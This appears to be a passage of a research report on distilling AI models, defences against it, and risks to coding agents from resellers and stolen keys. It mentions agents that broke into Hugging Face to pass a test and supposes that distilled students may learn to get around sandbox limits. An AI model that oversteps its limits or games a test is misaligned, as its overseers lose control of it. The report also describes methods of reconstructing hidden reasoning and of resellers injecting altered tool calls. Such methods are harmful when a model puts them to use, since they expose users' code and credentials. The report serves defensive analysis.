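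A trait can also pass through data unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025). They told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and trained a student on the numbers alone. The student sometimes showed a preference for cats too. A teacher with weakened refusals might pass on that weakness in the same way, even if the developer had removed every harmful example from the data.

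However, this is an unlikely route from Claude to a Chinese lab's model. Cloud and colleagues did not see the effect when teacher and student had different base models. The 2026 paper also argues that the effect depends on LoRA. Outsiders can't check that explanation for the GPT models in the original experiment, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

The developers' warning is partly right, because distillation can weaken a student's refusals and doesn't reliably pass on the teacher's. But this applies equally to lawful distillation, and a developer can add its own safety training afterwards. Finding out whether a particular lab did so requires testing its model.

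### Hidden reasoning

Hiding a model's reasoning substantially hurts the performance of a student trained directly on its answers. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) fine-tuned two small models on the output of GPT-5.4 mini, which shows only answers and summaries. They then trained a separate model to write plausible reasoning for those answers, and fine-tuned the students on that reasoning instead. The table gives accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems.

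| Training data | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 13.0% |
| Its answers and summaries | 19.8% | 16.4% |
| Its answers with reconstructed reasoning | 76.0% | 52.4% |
| R1's own answers and reasoning | 72.2% | 59.6% |

Training on answers and summaries made both student models worse, while training on reconstructed reasoning made both better than they were at the start. Ten thousand queries to GPT-5.4 mini cost about $173, so price would not deter a company.

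The last row makes this look less like theft, because Llama improved more from training on the reasoning of R1, an open model that anyone may use, than from training on the reconstruction. R1 is about as good at maths as GPT-5.4 mini. When Zhang and colleagues built the reconstruction with a much weaker open model, Qwen scored 73.2% after training on it and 63.2% after training on the weaker model's own reasoning. Llama scored about the same with either (48.3% and 48.8%). The researchers expect the method to help most when the target is much stronger than any model whose reasoning the collector can see.

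Hiding a model's reasoning offers less protection for agents, because the provider has to send tool calls in readable form and a student model can learn from them. It also prevents honest customers from checking how the model reached an answer. Summaries of the reasoning can introduce false statements and leave out key steps, according to *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026).

### Altered answers

A provider can instead show the reasoning but make it harmful to learn from. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that does this as the model writes. The provider keeps a small proxy model to stand in for the unknown student, and a copy of the proxy adjusted to be slightly worse at the task. Tokens that the worse copy favours are likely to harm a student, so the provider adds λ·Δ(w) to the log-probability of each token w, where Δ(w) measures how strongly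 the worse copy favours w and λ sets the size of the adjustment.

In tests on school maths problems, the teacher still got 70% right, but the student did worse than if it had never trained on the teacher's answers. Simply making the teacher's word choice more random harmed the student as much only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%.

Libon and colleagues repeated the test with a slightly more determined collector and found that most of the harm disappeared. Deleting repeated passages from the collected text alone brought the student back above its starting level. When the collector could also make twice as many queries as there were questions, the student recovered almost fully at the three mildest settings. A provider can't easily forbid repeat queries, because honest customers also ask again when they get a wrong answer.

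The defence reduced the student's accuracy by about 40%, but it also reduced the teacher's by about 20%, a loss that a provider could hardly impose on all its customers.

Rewriting a model's reasoning after it has finished doesn't change the final answer. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that a small Llama student scored 57.7% on school maths after training on clean reasoning and 8.6% after training on rewritten reasoning. Training only on the answers gave 5.2%, so a collector can't get around the defence by discarding the reasoning. But Libon and colleagues list rewriting among the methods tested only against collectors who ask each question once and don't clean the results, so it could prove as fragile as antidistillation sampling.

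How much the rewriting harms honest customers depends largely on what it changes. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) tries to keep all the information, and its human judges found that it largely did. *Hiding in Plain Sight* instead corrupts key steps in ways that are harder to spot than the oddities earlier methods introduced. That is worse for customers, who probably can't find errors that a rival can't find.

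Some providers already alter what customers receive. According to Libon and colleagues, leaked source code for Claude Code showed that Anthropic's API silently added fake tool definitions to the prompts of some sessions and summarised the reasoning between tool calls.

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) proposes a defence against collectors who use many accounts that leaves the quality of each individual answer unchanged. It links the random draws behind different accounts' answers, so the pooled answers contain less new information than independent ones would. Student models trained on the pooled answers did worse in maths and coding tests. The method is suited to countering the fraud networks that Anthropic describes, although a collector who sent very different questions from each account would presumably lose less.

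### Watermarks

A watermark can reveal distillation afterwards, though it does not stop it. The provider uses a secret key to make its model slightly favour certain tokens, and a student model trained on the output picks up the same preference. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) cites tests in which the chance of seeing such a pattern in a model not trained on watermarked text was below 1 in 10³⁰.

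*TextSeal* (2026) found even stronger signals, and its student models gained 10 to 15 points on school maths, about as much as those trained on unmarked text. The watermark therefore makes distillation detectable without hindering it. Detection requires the student's token probabilities, which can be obtained for models with published weights. *Watermark Basins* (2026) describes a test that needs only the suspect model's answers.

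In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), a student model acquired a detectable mark from its teacher even though the teacher only scored the student's answers, as Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude do. Further training did not erase the mark, but deliberate attempts to remove it weakened it.

Anthropic published an explanation of Claude's text watermark in August 2026. An outside laboratory could use the watermark to help show whether particular Qwen models trained on Claude's output, which is the weakest part of Anthropic's case against Alibaba. The laboratory would need to compare any signal in those models with the signal in models trained only on ordinary web pages. The test would not show who collected Claude's output or how, because watermarked text also circulates on the web and through resellers.

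## Where sandbox security and distillation meet

No public report describes a distillation campaign that used a sandbox escape, or an escape that supplied data for distillation. In the campaigns that Anthropic, OpenAI and the US agencies describe, the operators got model outputs through accounts, resellers and stolen keys. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to pass a test.

### The OpenCode breach

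The closest case is a theft of keys from OpenCode, which makes an open-source coding agent. On the night of October 16, 2026, attackers got into an old system that was part of OpenCode Console, a service that stores a team's keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. OpenCode called the breach "related to a large-scale distillation attack" and said it affected 1.4% of Console users, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026). Some users reported more than $1,000 in unauthorised charges, according to Financiarul's *Breșa OpenCode a adus unor utilizatori taxări de peste 1.000 de dolari* (2026).

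There is no sign that an agent escaped a sandbox in the OpenCode leak, and the link to distillation is unproven. Antipov (2026) notes in *Хакерская дистилляция на максималках* that OpenCode hadn't explained how the attackers got in or what the leak had to do with distillation. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, objected to calling a theft of keys distillation. The objection is sound, because a thief can use a stolen key for other purposes or sell it to a transfer station.

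Stolen keys could supply enough text for serious distillation, though. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* describes attackers who used one key for three weeks. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) gives a price of $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable. At that price, $600,000 would buy up to 12 billion output tokens, nearly three times the size of R1's distillation set. The thieves' purpose can't be inferred from the amount.

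The OpenCode breach also exposes a weakness in a standard sandbox precaution. Console stored the keys centrally so that team members never saw them, much as OpenAI recommends keeping real keys away from an agent's code. This protects the keys from a careless or manipulated agent, but puts many customers' keys in one place. Separate keys for each project, with spending limits, would reduce the damage whether keys are stolen through an agent or from the central store.

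### Coding agents as a source of training data

Agent traces are valuable training data, which makes coding products attractive to distillers. The NSA, CISA and FBI accuse MiniMax of distilling reasoning and software-engineering skills from Claude Code in late 2025. They say MiniMax also used Claude Code to write, analyse and refine code for its own software development.

Using Claude Code to write software counts as distillation only if MiniMax also trained on the saved sessions, and the agencies don't say whether it did. Their account fits Anthropic's February report on MiniMax but may be based on it.

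The agencies don't explain why MiniMax tried to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product. One possible reason is to produce traces in which the agent never calls itself Claude, so that the name wouldn't have to be removed later. A distiller might care because a model trained on traces containing the name could identify itself as Claude, as Kimi K3 tends to do.

DeepSeek allegedly recognised requests from customers running its models inside coding tools such as Claude Code and forwarded them to Claude Opus, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). A developer who had chosen DeepSeek's model would not have known that Claude was directing the agent.

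### Fake tools in Claude Code

Anthropic accidentally published Claude Code's source code on March 30, 2026, and confirmed the leak, according to *Inside Claude Code*. The code revealed the fake tool definitions that Libon and colleagues mention. Trend Micro, a security firm, describes them as protection against competitors who train on Claude Code's traffic. A student model trained on that traffic would learn about tools that don't exist.

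Tenki, which sells a code-review tool, objects that the fake tool definitions go into the same prompt that guides the customer's agent. The objection is fair in principle, but the direct harm is probably small. If Claude called a tool that the program didn't have, the program would return an error and the agent would waste a step.

The benefit is just as uncertain. The leaked code runs on the user's computer and doesn't show what Anthropic's servers do with the setting, so outsiders can't tell how many sessions contained fake tools or whether those tools spoiled anyone's training. A distiller could probably remove most of the fake tools by deleting every tool definition that a trace never uses.

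### What resellers can read and change

A developer who uses a transfer station sends the agent's requests to the reseller, which decrypts them and passes them on. The requests contain the files the agent has opened and the output of its commands, including any passwords in them. The reseller can also change the model's reply before returning it. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Agent Is Mine* that model providers offer no cryptographic check that the tool call a customer receives is the one the model wrote.

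Training a model to resist prompt injection doesn't help here, because the reseller changes the reply after the model has written it. For the experiments in *Router-Side Injection* (2026), Fu and colleagues prepared 400 altered replies for four coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. Some replaced the model's whole reply. Others kept the model's explanation and added an action, or reworded the explanation to match the new action, which a person approving commands could easily miss.

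Two studies have looked for such tampering in commercial services. In *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, Liu and colleagues tested 428 routers, services that pass requests to several model providers. They gave an agent realistic tasks, ran every returned command in a sandbox, and watched for unexpected connections and file changes. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared 20 resellers with the official services.

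| | Liu and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 28 paid and 400 free services | 20 services |
| Where they found them | Taobao, Xianyu, Shopify shops and public communities | AI models' recommendations, community lists and web searches |
| Test | Agent tasks, with planted credentials | Fixed coding and setup questions; no commands run |
| Malicious code | 9 services (1 paid, 8 free) | None confirmed in 3,332 responses |
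| Other findings | 17 services touched planted cloud credentials; 1 took cryptocurrency | 4 returned tool calls that the customer had disabled; 5 reported 4,200 to 60,000 extra input tokens |

The results don't conflict. If 2.1% (nine of 428) were the true rate everywhere, a sample of 20 would contain no malicious service about 65% of the time. The samples also differ, because Wu and colleagues mostly recruited services with English interfaces that took credit cards or PayPal, which leaves out much of the Chinese market. Two routers in the larger study used triggers to avoid detection, and a fixed set of harmless questions could miss that behaviour. Wu and colleagues warn against combining their rate with the earlier one.

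The calls to disabled tools matter because a customer may turn a tool off for safety, so an agent program should refuse such calls itself. None of the four resellers repeated the fault when Wu and colleagues tested again 11 to 18 days later, so a single check of a reseller isn't enough. The extra input tokens could be inflated counts or hidden instructions that the reseller added to the prompt, which might change what an agent does.

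Neither study could measure how many resellers keep their customers' data, since a service can copy everything and still return the right answer. But Liu and colleagues did show how much data such a service could collect. They put weakly secured decoy services online, and 440 Codex sessions passed through them, exposing 99 credentials. In 401 of the sessions (91%), the agent was running without approval prompts, so it could have acted on an altered reply immediately.

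Qian (2026) is more cautious than Anthropic about whether resellers sell the logs they record, writing in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that the logs "may have become a commodity" for purposes from model training to fraud. Datasets of Claude's reasoning with no clear origin circulate publicly, but this doesn't establish that resellers supplied them.

Avoiding resellers may not be enough to keep code private. According to Exame, Anthropic found that some of the exchanges contained sensitive information from individuals, multinational companies and people linked to governments. If Anthropic's account is right, a company could buy directly from Moonshot or DeepSeek and still have its data pass through fraudulent accounts to a US provider it did not choose.

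### Copied models in other people's sandboxes

A sandbox is part of the runtime, so a lab that distills a model doesn't copy its sandbox. If the lab publishes the new model's weights, anyone can run it with whatever sandbox they like, or none, and no provider will be monitoring their use. The same is true of open models trained lawfully. Anthropic argues that open release multiplies the danger of distilled models because these models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

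Distillation can make a student model less likely to refuse harmful requests, but refusing such requests is different from staying inside a sandbox. No public experiment appears to have tested whether a student inherits its teacher's tendency to exceed the limits set for it.

Distillation might teach a student model to get around sandbox restrictions, because developers often keep only successful traces for training. This can preserve a trace in which the teacher finished the task by getting around a restriction, and discard one in which it correctly stopped and reported that the task was impossible. Boundary-crossing would then be more common in the student's training data than in the teacher's behavior. This idea is a guess until someone tests it, which a researcher could do by training two otherwise identical students, one with those traces and one without, and putting both in a deliberately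 weakened sandbox like Anthropic's.

There is better evidence that operators sometimes don't know which model they are running. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which audited 24 endpoints at three unofficial resellers, warns that safety tests done through such resellers may describe a different model from the one named. Wu and colleagues found that seven of ten cheap resellers and two of ten others gave answers that differed from the official model's. Changed settings or instructions could also explain the different answers, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Still, a company that picks a model because the model rarely leaves its sandbox needs to know that it is getting that model.

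### Defences that work against each other

Hiding a model's reasoning from distillers also hides it from customers who want to supervise their agents. OpenAI's monitors and METR's investigation both relied on agents' full reasoning, whereas a customer gets only a summary. The loss is limited, because customers still see the agent's commands, and Anthropic's monitor did better on the Mythos 5 incident without the written reasoning. A provider could also run a monitor on the full reasoning and send the alerts to the customer.

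Altered answers are more dangerous for agents than for people reading a chat, because a person may notice a bad answer before using it, while an agent may run a faulty command immediately. Small losses in quality also add up. If a task takes 50 steps and each must be right, an agent that is 99% reliable per step finishes 61% of the time, and one that is 97% reliable finishes 22% of the time. The gap would usually be smaller in practice because agents can correct some of their mistakes, but they can't always undo serious ones, such as deleting a database.

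Secretly moving a suspected distiller to a weaker model carries another risk if the suspicion is wrong. Models differ greatly in how well they resist prompt injection and how often they cross limits, and a customer may have relaxed its approval rules because the model it bought did well on both. Those relaxed rules would then apply to the weaker model without the customer knowing. This strengthens the case for checking the customer's identity first, or refusing the request openly, when the account's agent can change files or run commands.

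Secret changes also make tampering harder to investigate, because a customer who receives a strange tool call can't tell whether the provider or a reseller altered it. Digital signatures from the provider would expose a reseller's changes, but they could also help distillers. A lab that buys old transcripts risks paying for a cheaper model's output sold as Claude's, and a signature would prove that the text was genuine. Signatures still seem worthwhile because they would protect agent users, and distillers already have other ways to get real outputs.

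Identity checks can make distillation and other misuse harder, but they require honest customers to give more personal data. They also create demand for borrowed identities. Qian reports that transfer stations sell access to Claude for as little as 10% of the official price, and that each new check has produced a market for evading it. Phone verification led to services that supply phone numbers in bulk, and live face checks led to operations that collect biometric data from people, many of them already disadvantaged.

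Tracing distillers also reduces other users' privacy. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude* reports a social media user's point that a company able to trace accounts to particular labs can also identify its other users. In one case from Anthropic's September report, investigators found a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in a reseller's account shared by more than a dozen unrelated customers. Anthropic had good reason to look, but telling that customer apart from the rest presumably meant examining other people's messages.

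Sharing such records between companies, as the agencies recommend, gives more companies the information and any mistakes in it. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators, which should reveal less than conversations would. But if one company wrongly flags a customer and others rely on its judgement, the customer could lose access to several services and not know which company to ask.
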